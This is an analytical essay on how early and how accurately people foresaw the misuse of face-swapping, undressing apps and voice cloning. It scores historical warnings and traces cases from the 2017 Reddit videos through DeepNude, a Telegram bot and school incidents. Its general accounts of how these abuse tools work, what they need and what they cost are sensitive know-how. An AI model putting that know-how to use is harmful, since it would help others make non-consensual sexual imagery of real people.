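# How early and how accurately the harms of deepfakes, undressing apps and voice cloning were foreseen

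## How a warning about misuse can be judged

Generative artificial intelligence is software that learns the patterns in a large collection of pictures, recordings or text and then produces new material of the same kind. People have used it to harm others since November 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called Deepfakes began posting pornographic videos in which film stars' faces replaced those of the performers. The user name became the technology's nickname, Knowable Magazine recounted in 2020. A deepfake is an authentic-seeming image, video or sound recording of a real person, made or altered with machine learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, fraudsters have since used imitated voices and faces to get company executives to transfer millions, and school pupils have made fake nudes of their classmates.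 Others have made deepfakes of politicians and mass-produced propaganda.

Someone had warned of each of these harms beforehand, in a government finding, a think-tank report, a newspaper, a security blog or a discussion thread. How good those warnings seem depends on the date chosen for the harm's arrival and on how much a warning must get right to count as good.

### What the four techniques do

Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's moving body. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the original deepfake method. A network called an encoder compresses pictures of two people, say a film star and a performer, into a compact code. Two other networks, called decoders, turn the code back into pictures. One is trained only on the star and the other only on the performer. According to a rough explanation in *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity*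 (2023), this works because the shared encoder learns what varies in any face, such as expression and pose, while each decoder learns the fixed features of its own person. To make the swap, the operator runs each frame of the performer through the encoder and then through the star's decoder, which produces the star's face with the performer's expression. The software then blends that face into the frame.

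This method needs fresh training for every pair of people. In 2020 this took a computer with a high-end graphics chip and perhaps 48 hours of processing, by Knowable Magazine's estimate. It also took plenty of footage of the person whose face the operator wanted, which exists for famous people. Newer methods that Li and colleagues review don't need training for each pair, and some of them take the identity from a network already trained to recognise faces.

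An undressing app, or nudify app, turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude by replacing the clothes with a made-up body and keeping the real face and background. It needs only one photograph. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, contrast this with an earlier technique that needed about 20 clear photographs of the target, and they cite services charging as little as six US cents an image. They found that detectors built to spot wholly synthetic pictures tend to miss these partial edits, so they had to train a separate detector, which caught 2,363 images that a commercial tool had passed as real.

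Voice cloning means producing new speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. A text-to-speech system works out the sounds and rhythm of a written sentence, converts them into a description of the sound's frequencies, and generates audio from that. An engineer can make the system sound like a particular person by retraining it on recordings of them. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, set the range for this "few-shot" cloning at a few seconds to five minutes of audio. "Zero-shot" cloning needs no retraining, because a separate module extracts the character of the voice from a short clip and the system speaks with it. Farid (2022), in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, wrote that recreating a voice usually took several hours of recordings, but that a British firm had restored the actor Val Kilmer's voice after throat surgery from only 30 minutes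 of recordings.

Text generators use a language model, a network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or more exactly the next fragment of a word, from the ones before it. The model writes by repeating this prediction, starting from the user's instruction. Most machine-written text doesn't use a real person's likeness, so it falls outside the definition of a deepfake, and people worry more about how much of it can be produced and how cheaply. It can also pass for human writing, as in one experiment covered in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where participants who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for a person's 77% of the time.

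### Warning, arrival and lead time

A warning is a dated public statement that a technique could or would be used to cause a particular harm. The harm's arrival can be dated to the first documented case involving that technique, or to the harm's spread, the point at which an official body, hotline, survey or court record shows that it is common. Lead time is the interval from a warning to one of those two dates, and it means little unless the date used is specified.

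Suppose a blogger writes in March 2016 that software will soon forge handwriting well enough to cheat banks, and a research institute publishes the same warning in March 2018. The first forged letter that a court confirms dates from September 2018. In March 2021 a national police force reports that such letters have become routine. The lead time is then anywhere from six months to five years, depending on which warning and which event are used to measure it.

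| Warning | Lead time to first documented case (September 2018) | Lead time to spread (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Blogger, March 2016 | 2 years 6 months | 5 years |
| Institute, March 2018 | 6 months | 3 years |

A writer could favor the blogger over the institute by quoting the blogger's five-year lead on the spread of the misuse and the institute's six-month lead on the first case. Both figures are correct. If a bank found a forged letter from January 2018 in its archive, the blogger's lead on the first case would shrink to one year and ten months. The institute's would become negative, because its warning described something that had already happened, though it would still have come three years before the spread.

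A warning's lead time also depends on where the count starts. Farid traces faked video back to a 1997 system that re-ordered a speaker's mouth movements to fit new words, and he notes that it prompted early discussion of trust in the age of digital manipulation. Counting from that system gives a lead time of about twenty years to the Reddit videos. That seems too generous, because people who saw that video could be faked had not necessarily foreseen what an anonymous hobbyist would do with a home computer.

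### Four questions to ask of any warning

1. Did the forecaster name the right kind of harm?
2. Did the forecaster name the right victims?
3. Did the forecaster get the means right, meaning the skill and money the abuse would take and the sort of person who would commit it?
4. Did the forecaster get the time right?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ask analysts counting past harms to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event harms them, and over what period. Forecasts need much the same details for the same reason. Without them, two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the harm occurred.

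In 2020 Adam Dodge, legal director of a Californian charity for victims of domestic abuse, told Knowable Magazine that deepfake pornography, which then showed mostly celebrities, would increasingly target people who were not famous. Dodge said abusers without technical skill no longer needed a real nude to threaten a victim and could "simply manufacture" one. Dodge was right about the harm and the means, including the unskilled perpetrators, and seems to have been right about the victims. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that jump comes from where researchers looked, since much of the earlier work covered a marketplace that admitted only celebrity targets. The 2026 figure is therefore good evidence that private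 victims had become common, but poor evidence of when. The timing of Dodge's warning can't be judged, because "increasingly" gives no date.

A warning can earn partial marks. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to score 81 forecasts that writers of the 1990s had made for 2020, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with steps between. A warning that cloned voices would be used for fraud, but only against banks, could be scored the same way. For timing, Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study in which a forecast passed if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a three-year forecast by about eleven months. It is better to keep the four marks separate, because a forecaster who gets the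 harm right but the victims wrong may send all the protection to the wrong people, and an average would hide that.

Kott and Perconti also had to decide when a technology counts as having arrived. A forecast may concern a component, a complete and usable system, or the capability that the system gives its users. The distinction matters for misuse because a laboratory can publish a face-swapping network years before anyone packages it as a free program, and more time may pass before people with no technical interest use it on someone they know.

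### Why "this could be abused" is a weak forecast

The warning "this could be abused" can hardly turn out false, because a single case confirms it and a lack of known cases doesn't refute it. "This will be common within three years" can be tested if "common" is defined, for instance as a certain number of reports to a hotline in a year. In the lecture *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, complains that prominent pundits leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Tetlock suspects that this is partly a survival skill.

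Readers interpret vague words about probability differently. In 1951, according to jasoncollins.blog's *Words of estimative probability*, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". The official Sherman Kent took that to mean odds of about 65%, but when he asked the board responsible for such estimates, its members gave answers from 20% to 80%. A forecaster who gives a number avoids this ambiguity, and the forecast can be scored by how close it was rather than only as right or wrong.

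One step in Kott and Perconti's method should therefore not carry over to warnings about misuse. Where a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote the sentence to say that it would be. That is reasonable for judging whether an idea was sound, but with misuse it would credit or blame writers for predicting harms that they had only said could happen.

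Vague warnings still have some value. The first person to describe a harm that nobody had thought of tells others where to look, and someone who later adds a date may be relying entirely on that description. Vague warnings earn marks for harm, victims and means if they are specific about them, but none for time.

### Who does the warning

A formal assessment is a forecast that a government, research institute, expert panel or company publishes in its own report. An informal technical community consists of programmers, researchers and hobbyists talking in public on forums, mailing lists and personal blogs. Institutions publish only a handful of forecasts, usually after some review, and these remain easy to find. Members of a technical community make thousands of guesses, and people later remember the ones that came true, a bias known as hindsight selection.

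Many of the relevant people fall between informal communities and institutions. Dodge worked with victims and was speaking to a journalist. The same article quotes Henry Ajder, an analyst at a start-up selling deepfake detection, who had both expertise and a commercial interest in the threat. It also describes a workshop that the human-rights organisation WITNESS co-hosted in June 2018, where technologists, activists, journalists and staff of social media platforms planned for a world with deepfakes. A security expert with a personal blog is perhaps the hardest to place, because they have professional knowledge but can publish without anyone's approval. Whichever group such bloggers are counted in will appear to have had more foresight. It is fairer to say in each case who was speaking and what, if anything, backed the statement.

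### Why arrival dates are uncertain

Nobody records when a new abuse begins. Mengesha and colleagues describe what has to happen before a harm appears in a public database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, and the database's collectors have to find the report and decide that it fits their definitions. Press articles about an incident often appear days, months or even years after it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the AI Incident Database, which draws almost entirely on English-language media. They caution that such data typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence". An abuse that began among Korean or Portuguese speakers may therefore be dated to when an English-language newspaper reported it.

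Other cases are recorded without proof. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, because outsiders often cannot establish what system was involved or whether the harm would have happened without it. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists, as can happen after a fraudulent telephone call. Listeners in one study took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a victim's certainty about the voice cannot show whether the caller used software or was a good mimic. Paeth and colleagues add that propaganda campaigns are difficult to record because they run for months across several platforms, with no single event that can be dated.

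Many victims of misuse probably go unrecorded. Cui and colleagues give three reasons why studies overlooked targets who are not famous. These targets are scattered, so no single case stands out. The images seldom leave the thread where they first appear, and the person shown may never learn of them. Private people also have less access to the press than celebrities and may prefer silence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment keeps some defrauded firms quiet too. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or about 350, said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate imagery of them, meaning sexual images made or shared without the person's consent. The AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI harm worldwide, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues consulted it in 2026. One incident can cover many victims, but the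 comparison gives some idea of how much goes unrecorded.

Errors in dating the first case tend to make lead times look too long. Hidden victims and slow reporting can make the first documented case later than the true first one, which gives the people who issued the warning too much credit. An early case that later proves false makes the lead time look too short, but this appears to be less common. The date when a misuse became widespread is also unreliable, because it depends on when an official body counted cases. A gap of a few months between two warnings is therefore very weak evidence that one person had more foresight than the other, while a gap of several years would probably remain after any correction to the dates.

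## Face-swapped sexual videos

Face-swapped pornography reached the public before the other harms, and its arrival is fairly easy to date because it appeared on an open forum. The warnings are harder to judge, because people had by then worried about forged video for two decades, but hardly any of them seem to have been thinking of sexual uses.

### Forged video from 1997 to 2016

Farid traces faked video back to the system described in *Video Rewrite* (Bregler, Covell and Slaney, 1997). The software cuts old footage of a speaker into short clips, each covering three successive speech sounds. Given a new soundtrack, it picks the clips with the closest sounds and lip shapes and blends their mouths into a background shot of the same person. From two minutes of President Kennedy speaking during the Cuban missile crisis, Bregler, Covell and Slaney produced a video of him saying "I never met Forrest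 Gump". They proposed the system for film dubbing, teleconferencing and special effects, and planned to add eyebrows that move with the pitch of the voice. They wrote nothing about misuse, perhaps because the results did not yet look dangerous. The Kennedy clips had fluttering lips, and the software found exactly matching sounds only 6% of the time.

*Lying with Pixels*, a 2000 article by the journalist Ivan Amato in Technology Review, opens by describing a clip of a 1998 skating competition from which software had removed the skater, Katarina Witt, and her shadow. Hollywood technicians could already do this frame by frame, but the new equipment could do it during a live broadcast. "Seeing may no longer be believing," said Norman Winarsky, a vice president at Sarnoff, the company that grew out of RCA's laboratories.

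Winarsky expected the necessary equipment, then an $80,000 box the size of a small refrigerator, to shrink to a card inside a video recorder that anyone could buy at the electronics chain Circuit City. Eric Haseltine, who ran research at Walt Disney Imagineering, predicted "with absolute certainty" that one person with a laptop would be able to script, act, light and distribute a production over a broadband network, and that viewers would not know the difference. Haseltine was thinking of a lone film-maker, but a hobbyist did something close to this in 2017.

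Amato's interviewees imagined political or military misuses. A government might fake a famine to win aid, or a broadcaster might show Saddam Hussein pouring himself a Scotch. Amato imagined people using the equipment at home, but only to add absent relatives to the tape of a family reunion or to remove strangers from it. Nobody in the article suggested that home users might make malicious fakes. John Pike, an intelligence analyst at the Federation of American Scientists and the article's sceptic, came closest. He thought governments and established organisations had too much credibility to lose to risk a fake. But he conceded that the internet was a way round this, because so much of what people post there passes no editor, and an anonymous Reddit user, for example, has no credibility to lose.

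### Face2Face, Synthesizing Obama and the warnings of 2017

By 2016 university researchers were demonstrating much of what Amato had described. Face2Face (2016) tracks a person's expressions through an ordinary webcam and transfers them, live, to the face in an existing video. Its makers demonstrated it on George W. Bush, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. Synthesizing Obama (2017) animates Barack Obama's face to match a recording of his voice. The Guardian's *The future of fake news* (2017) covers both, and the dangers it describes are hoaxes about public figures, such as Trump declaring war on North Korea. One of its joke examples is a sexual confession by Trump, but it involves faked speech, not a faked body.

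The researchers were calmer. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, one of the scientists behind Synthesizing Obama, hoped the work would lead to lifelike video calls with distant relatives. Asked about misuse in Radiolab's *Breaking News* (2019), Kemelmacher-Shlizerman accepted that people could make fake videos with it, guessed that viewers would become more sceptical once they knew, and was "not worried too much". The interview is probably much older than the 2019 transcript, so it is only rough evidence of what researchers thought before the Reddit videos. The Obama team had used 17 hours of footage and, in a remark quoted in ABC News (Australia)'s *Deep fakes* (2018), thought it would be hard to gather enough to train the system on somebody who was not a celebrity. They offered this as a technical limitation, but it also implies that famous people would be the first victims, and that private people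 would be safe only while the software needed so much footage.

The Face2Face team left less evidence of foresight. In 2018 Michael Zollhöfer, one of its members, urged viewers to be more critical of video without proof of origin. The article containing his advice, now in the AI Incident Database, calls fake news "the most obvious concern", although face-swapped pornography had appeared several months earlier.

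In a July 2017 report on AI and national security for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan warned that forged audio and video were quickly getting better and cheaper, and that lying persuasively would become much easier. They were concerned with intelligence work, where analysts would have more sources to consult and more lies to sort out.

Allen also wrote an essay for general readers, Wired's *AI Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy*, published on 1 July 2017. It gives three examples of videos that viewers could still safely believe: a politician taking a bribe, a soldier committing a war crime and "a celebrity starring in a sex tape". Allen wrote that artificial intelligence would soon make it unsafe to believe such videos. The essay appeared four months before the Reddit videos and is the only published warning from before them that mentions a faked sexual recording.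 But the sex tape is only one item in a list, and Allen was worried about the loss of video as evidence. The essay does not discuss the harm to the woman in such a tape.

### The older trade in faked nudes

Face-swapped sexual videos had a visible precedent in faked pictures of celebrities. According to IBTimes UK, the Reddit user Deepfakes made the first videos for r/celebfakes, a section of Reddit where people already shared such pictures. Commercial sites also had an audience for sexual images of celebrities. One of them, Celeb Jihad, regularly posted nudes of famous women, some of them stolen by hackers, and soon added face-swapped videos.

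The demand, the victims and the places to publish all existed before the technique did, and machine learning only had to extend an established practice from still pictures to video. A forecaster in 2016 could have asked who was already forging images of real people and why, and would probably soon have thought of pornography. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist, told ABC News in 2018 that the pornography was "100 per cent predictable". He may well be right, but he said this after the videos had appeared.

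### How the videos arrived

Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the opening of the forum r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017. Posts on r/celebfakes may be slightly older, so the first documented case is from that date or a little earlier. Press coverage followed on 11 December, when Samantha Cole of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017), about a video that appeared to show the actress Gal Gadot. Its maker had used free software libraries, a home computer and pictures from Google's image search, stock collections and YouTube. The video was believable at first glance, though the face did not always track the head correctly.

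In mid-January 2018 another user, Deepfakeapp, released FakeApp, a Windows program that let people without programming skills run the whole process. They still needed an Nvidia graphics chip, hundreds or thousands of pictures of the victim and several hours of training, according to The Register's *FYI* (2018). The forum had just over 17,000 followers when that article appeared in late January. It had more than 91,000 when Reddit banned it on 7 February, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. Some of that growth must have come from the press coverage.

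Private women were among the victims almost from the start. Before the ban, users had moved on from actresses to former high-school girlfriends and other people who did not know their faces were being used, according to Vice's *The toxic online culture of AI-assisted porn*. In January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* opened with a woman whose face someone had put on a pornographic actress's body, and described creators who took photographs of "everyday women" from the web.

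The ban scattered the community but did not end it. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) records that a replacement site, MrDeepFakes, opened eight days later.

### Deeptrace's count

The best early measure of how far the practice had spread comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection and so had some interest in finding a large number. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of the videos, and mainstream pornography sites held another 802. Together these account for the widely quoted figure that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. Among the dedicated sites with available viewing figures, the four largest had drawn more than 134 million views in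 total.

Ajder and colleagues looked for dedicated deepfake pornography sites by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website" and following links from deepfake forums. They also searched for "deepfake" on the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites and counted the results, except on one site that had blocked the word, where they searched by hand. The same search on YouTube returned too many videos about deepfakes, so they counted videos from channels that mainly published deepfakes. They also searched Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion.

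This method has a bias that matters for the argument about politics and pornography, because it finds only videos that somebody has labelled as deepfakes or that sit on a site or channel known for them. A forged video of a politician that is meant to fool voters carries no such label, and if the forgery works nobody adds one later. The method would also miss a single fake on an ordinary YouTube channel and anything that people passed around on messaging apps. All the sources were in English. The count of pornographic deepfakes may be too high, because two of the sites may have included some videos made without AI, and Ajder and colleagues counted them anyway. They also treated the pornography as non-consensual without checking, which is a reasonable assumption when the people shown are film actresses and South Korean pop singers.

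The count includes 622 videos that are not pornographic. If the searches missed nine out of ten such videos, the true number would be about 6,200, and pornography would still make up 69% of the total. Its share would fall to half only if the searches missed about 96% of the other videos and none of the pornography. The reported 96% share for pornography deserves little trust as an exact figure, but the conclusion that most deepfake videos in 2019 were sexual seems safe.

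The figures on victims are much weaker. Ajder and colleagues report that everyone in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman and that 99% worked in entertainment. They took names from video titles on five sites and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of mostly well-known people. A video of somebody's former girlfriend is unlikely to have her full name in the title, she is unlikely to have a Wikidata entry, and the video may never have reached a public site. The 99% figure therefore describes the public trade and does not reflect what Vice and the Inquirer had already reported about private women.

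### Did experts expect forged politics and get pornography?

This is mostly right for the published warnings. Those from Amato's interviewees, the Guardian and the Belfer Center report were all about statesmen, soldiers or spies, and only Allen's essay in Wired gives a sexual example. But the people whose views were published were mostly intelligence analysts, journalists and film engineers, and reporters asked them about news and war. Nobody was interviewing people who spent time on r/celebfakes, who might have given a different answer.

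Much of the commentary also stayed focused on politics after sexual deepfakes had appeared. Early in 2018, when the Reddit videos were already in the news, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote on the Lawfare blog about fakes of politicians taking bribes or committing adultery. Rolling Stone's headline for the Reddit story was *Face-Swapping Porn: How a Creepy Internet Trend Could Threaten Democracy*. In October 2019 Henry Ajder complained in Tech Times that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud", and that people were forgetting a harm that women were already suffering. The two political crises that Ajder and colleagues examined, in Gabon and Malaysia, centred on videos in which experts found no sign of manipulation.

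I think one reason for the blind spot is that nearly all the warnings assumed a forged video does harm when people believe it. Viewers of most of the Reddit videos knew they were fake, because the forum's name made it clear and its members swapped tips on making them. The women in them suffered anyway. Citron, quoted by Ajder and colleagues, wrote that such videos tell people "their bodies are not their own". Even someone who understood the technology well would have missed this harm if they looked only for deception.

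The table applies the four questions to the main warnings. It gives lead times to November 2017, when the forum opened, and to July 2019, when Deeptrace finished collecting its data. The second date stands in for the videos' spread because no official body had counted them by then.

| Warning | Harm | Victims | Means | Time | Lead to first case | Lead to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winarsky and Haseltine in Amato, 2000 | No | No | Largely: one person, cheap equipment | "Soon", no date | 17 years | 19 years |
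| The Guardian, 2017 | No | Partly: public figures | Partly: easy tools, but no hobbyists | "Soon", no date | A few months | About 2 years |
| Allen in Wired, July 2017 | Partly: a sex tape, as false evidence | Partly: celebrities | Partly: easy and cheap | "About to", no date | 4 months | 2 years |

The long lead times in the top row mean little because that warning was about something else. Winarsky and Haseltine correctly predicted that the tools would reach ordinary people, but this did not help the eventual victims. Allen's warning is the best of the three, though four months would have been too little time to prepare even if a reader had singled out the sex tape in its list. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which contained an expert panel's forecasts, came out later in February 2018, after Reddit had closed the forum.

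### Forecasts from the first weeks

Once the videos were on Reddit, the kind of harm was clear, and people turned to predicting how fast the tools would spread. Several of these forecasts included dates, which makes them easier to check for accuracy.

IBTimes UK reported that in December 2017 Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Motherboard that faultless, easy-to-use deepfake technology would be "widespread" in a year or two, meaning by the end of 2019. He was about half right. In the summer of 2019 Ajder and colleagues found websites selling custom deepfakes for as little as $2.99, so people with no skill could get one. But many of the programs they found still required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics chip, and one of the websites needed 250 photographs and two days. Whether the technology was faultless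 is a matter of judgment, because nobody had defined the term.

Sandra Upson of Wired made a bolder prediction, reproduced in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Is Killing the Uncanny Valley and Our Grasp On Reality*, that AI-made media would look and sound "completely real" in 2018. She was wrong about video. That year the machine-learning researcher Mehrtash Harandi told ABC News that the videos were often blurry, with mouths that didn't quite match the words, and Farid said that experts could still tell they were fake.

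Wright (2018), in *Welcome to the age of 'deepfake' porn*, told New Statesman readers that a starring role in a sex film was "just a few selfies away". The article was right about where the technology was heading but badly wrong about how close it was. Making such a film then took hundreds of pictures, and a year and a half later one of the services that Ajder and colleagues found still asked for 250. A week after Wright, Farokhmanesh (2018), in *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web*, made the best prediction of the period, that Reddit's ban had come too late and there was "no stuffing this technology back in", and MrDeepFakes opened within days.

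FakeApp's maker told The Register that some users would abuse the program and that nobody could stop them, but that the community would mostly continue to use it for "creative, innovative, and positive work". Deeptrace's count makes the last prediction hard to defend. A member of the forum similarly argued that it was better for "benign porn creators" to have the technique than blackmailers, but their having it would not keep it from blackmailers. The Register's reporter was much more accurate, expecting fake sexual videos of former partners and of children.

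The prediction about software became the best known, partly because others made it bolder. The maker hoped to streamline FakeApp "in the coming days and weeks" and eventually to let users pick a video, download a ready-trained network for a face and make the swap "with the press of one button". *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018), a post on the security company Sophos's blog, turned this into a promise that everyone would be able to make deepfakes at the press of a button within weeks. The maker had set no deadline for the one-button version, but the blog's prediction was years too early. In 2021, Karen Hao's *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos* described a website that made the swap with a click. Such software came sooner for still pictures, with DeepNude, an undressing app released in June 2019 that took 30 seconds per picture.

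## Apps that undress people in photographs

An undressing app needs one photograph of the victim, whereas a face-swapped video needed hundreds. DeepNude, the first such app to become famous, went on sale on 23 June 2019, nearly twenty months after r/deepfakes opened. That left time to foresee it, but nobody appears to have published a specific warning, even though a group of researchers had published sample results a year before the app's release.

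### Research before DeepNude

*The Naked Truth*, a 2008 paper by Bălan and Black of Brown University, described software that estimated people's body shapes from pictures of them wearing clothes. The software had learned from more than 2,000 body scans how human shapes vary. It could combine several poses, because clothes that hang loose in one pose may lie close to the body in another. The output was a three-dimensional model of the person's shape, not a fake nude photograph.

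Balan and Black (2008), in the slides for their talk *Shape Under Clothing*, objected to X-ray and radio-wave scanners because they see through clothing, and proposed ordinary pictures as the non-invasive alternative. That was fair for a method that only estimates body shape, but it suggests how easily an expert could regard a photograph as harmless. Brown University's *Michael Black and Alexandru Balan Create Program To Calculate Body Shape* (2008) listed fashion, film, forensics, sports medicine and video games as uses for the program.

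A Brazilian group, More, Souza and colleagues, came much closer in *Seamless Nudity Censorship* (2018). To protect young people who come across nudity online, they wrote software that paints bikinis onto photographs of naked women. The software also learned to do the reverse. In a short passage on "byproduct results", they printed examples of women in bikinis whom it had undressed, and remarked that the task was "not in the scope of this work". They did not discuss what other people might do with it. They also planned to build the bikini filter into a web browser.

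Synced's trade article *CycleGAN Bikini Fix for Nudes* (August 2018) described the filter in detail but did not mention the reverse process, removing clothes. In the only comment beneath it, a reader called the filter the most stupid use of AI imaginable. Nine days after DeepNude's launch, The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) pointed out that the app did the reverse of what the Brazilian system did. By then the capability had been public for about a year. Readers of the paper seem to have judged the system as a content filter, which is how they had encountered it.

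Somebody may have warned of undressing apps in a forum thread that has since vanished, or in the research on virtual fitting, which aims to show shoppers wearing clothes they have not bought. Virtual fitting and undressing both replace what a person in a photograph is wearing. In June 2019 a poster in the Slashdot discussion *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* argued that software able to lay a nude body over a woman's picture could also lay clothes over it, and that every online clothes shop would want this.

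The wish to see through clothes is old. DeepNude's anonymous maker, who went by Alberto, told Vice in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* that the idea came from advertisements for X-ray glasses in magazines of the 1960s and 1970s.

### Warnings drawn from face swapping

The closest thing to a warning was reporting on face-swapped videos of private people. In January 2018 IBTimes UK quoted a user who had collected hundreds of pictures from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages.

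A year later The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that users of deepfake forums were asking for videos of "coworkers, classmates, and friends", at a going rate of about $20. One man had supplied 491 photographs of a woman's face, and a team of volunteers made the video in two days. Adam Dodge, the legal director of the Californian domestic abuse charity, had just trained detectives and sheriff's deputies on how an abusive partner might use such fakes, and told the paper that "everybody is a potential target". A 26-year-old deepfake maker who called himself Cerciusx turned down personal requests because the results could spread across a school campus or a workplace and scar somebody's life.

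Dodge and Cerciusx were right about the victims, but they were warning about a technique that required many photographs and a skilled or patient operator. Neither described a program that would let someone with no skill make a nude from a single picture. Even specialists seem to have been unprepared for such a program. Vice reported that Hany Farid, who had called face-swapped pornography predictable, was shocked by DeepNude and how easy it was to use.

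### What people forecast when DeepNude closed

Vice's article appeared on 26 June 2019, and the traffic it brought crashed DeepNude's website. The next day the makers announced they were withdrawing the program. They wrote that the probability of misuse was "too high", according to BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. The site had received more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads in five days.

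Forecasts of DeepNude's spread and misuse came immediately. Business Insider reported that the app's makers expected "some copies" to be shared on the web. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against non-consensual intimate imagery, wrote that the app "will be used" despite its withdrawal, according to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). Katelyn Bowden, who ran another campaign group, told Vice that anyone could now become a victim of revenge porn without ever having taken a nude photograph.

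On Slashdot, a news site for programmers, one poster predicted that people would reverse-engineer the app and that new ones would appear, "Some better, some worse". Another foresaw trouble from "an angry ex or coworker". Both were right, but many of the thread's 196 comments were jokes, and some of the serious ones were wrong. One poster thought the app worked only on women who had already appeared on pornography sites and was therefore "useless". Another dismissed the idea that a fake nude might put a woman at risk of assault.

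The optimists were the least accurate. "I'm glad DeepNude is dead," the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote on 28 June. Four days later The Register found hundreds of people sharing copies of the paid version, a chat server with more than 20,000 members who wanted it, and programmers who had fixed its faults and removed the mark labelling its pictures as fake. The makers had written that they did not want to make money this way, but on 19 July they sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

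By then the app was known to have been used on a private individual. Poynter (2019) retold the story of Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore who was one of dozens of victims. She found an old picture of herself on a sex forum, altered to make her look naked.

Alberto also made one of the few forecasts in this history with a time frame: "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year." It cannot be tested, because later programs could copy what Alberto had released. Someone may already have done it. According to an article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, some undressing websites claim to have been in business since 2018. This is weak evidence, because sellers have an interest in seeming well established. If the claim is true, such services existed before both DeepNude and the warnings of January 2019, so those warnings gave no advance notice.

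### The Telegram bot

The best early evidence of the apps' spread comes from Sensity, formerly Deeptrace. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) investigated an automated account, or bot, on the messaging service Telegram. The bot opened on 11 July 2019, two weeks after DeepNude's withdrawal, and probably ran on an open-source version of the same software. It was free, worked on a phone and did its processing on somebody else's computers, so users no longer needed a graphics chip.

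By the end of July 2020 the bot's users had posted 104,852 fake nudes in two public channels. Ajder and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the number of women affected. It may count some women more than once, but it omits the unknown number of pictures that users kept or passed on privately. In a poll that the bot's operators ran, 70% of users who answered said they were targeting private individuals and 16% celebrities. Users may not have answered truthfully, but the pictures in the channels largely confirmed the result, since most seemed to come from social media pages or private messages.

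Almost all the named victims in Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos a year earlier were entertainers. Its method favoured famous names, but the difference in technique probably matters too. Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, told BuzzFeed News for *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* that the bot had so many victims who were private individuals because a single profile picture was enough.

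The company warned that attackers could use the images to shame victims in front of relatives and friends or extort money, though it could not tell how often this was already happening outside Telegram. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), a summary by one of the investigators, records that neither Telegram nor VK, the Russian social network where the bot advertised, had replied by the time of publication. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation.

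### From websites to schools

By 2023, demand had spread well beyond one bot. The network analysis company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 undressing services in September of that year. Some of these visitors will only have been curious, and the count does not measure how many images were made or how many victims there were.

The first widely reported school cases came that autumn. In September, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had been sharing fake nudes of more than twenty girls, and in October a similar case came to light at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. In November, police in Brazil were investigating pupils in Recife, Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Nudes of Schoolgirls Spark Police Investigations in Brazil* (2023), an entry in a monitor that gathers press reports. The appearance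 of cases in three countries within three months may partly reflect editors having learned to recognise the story, and pupils had probably been doing this for some time before anyone reported it.

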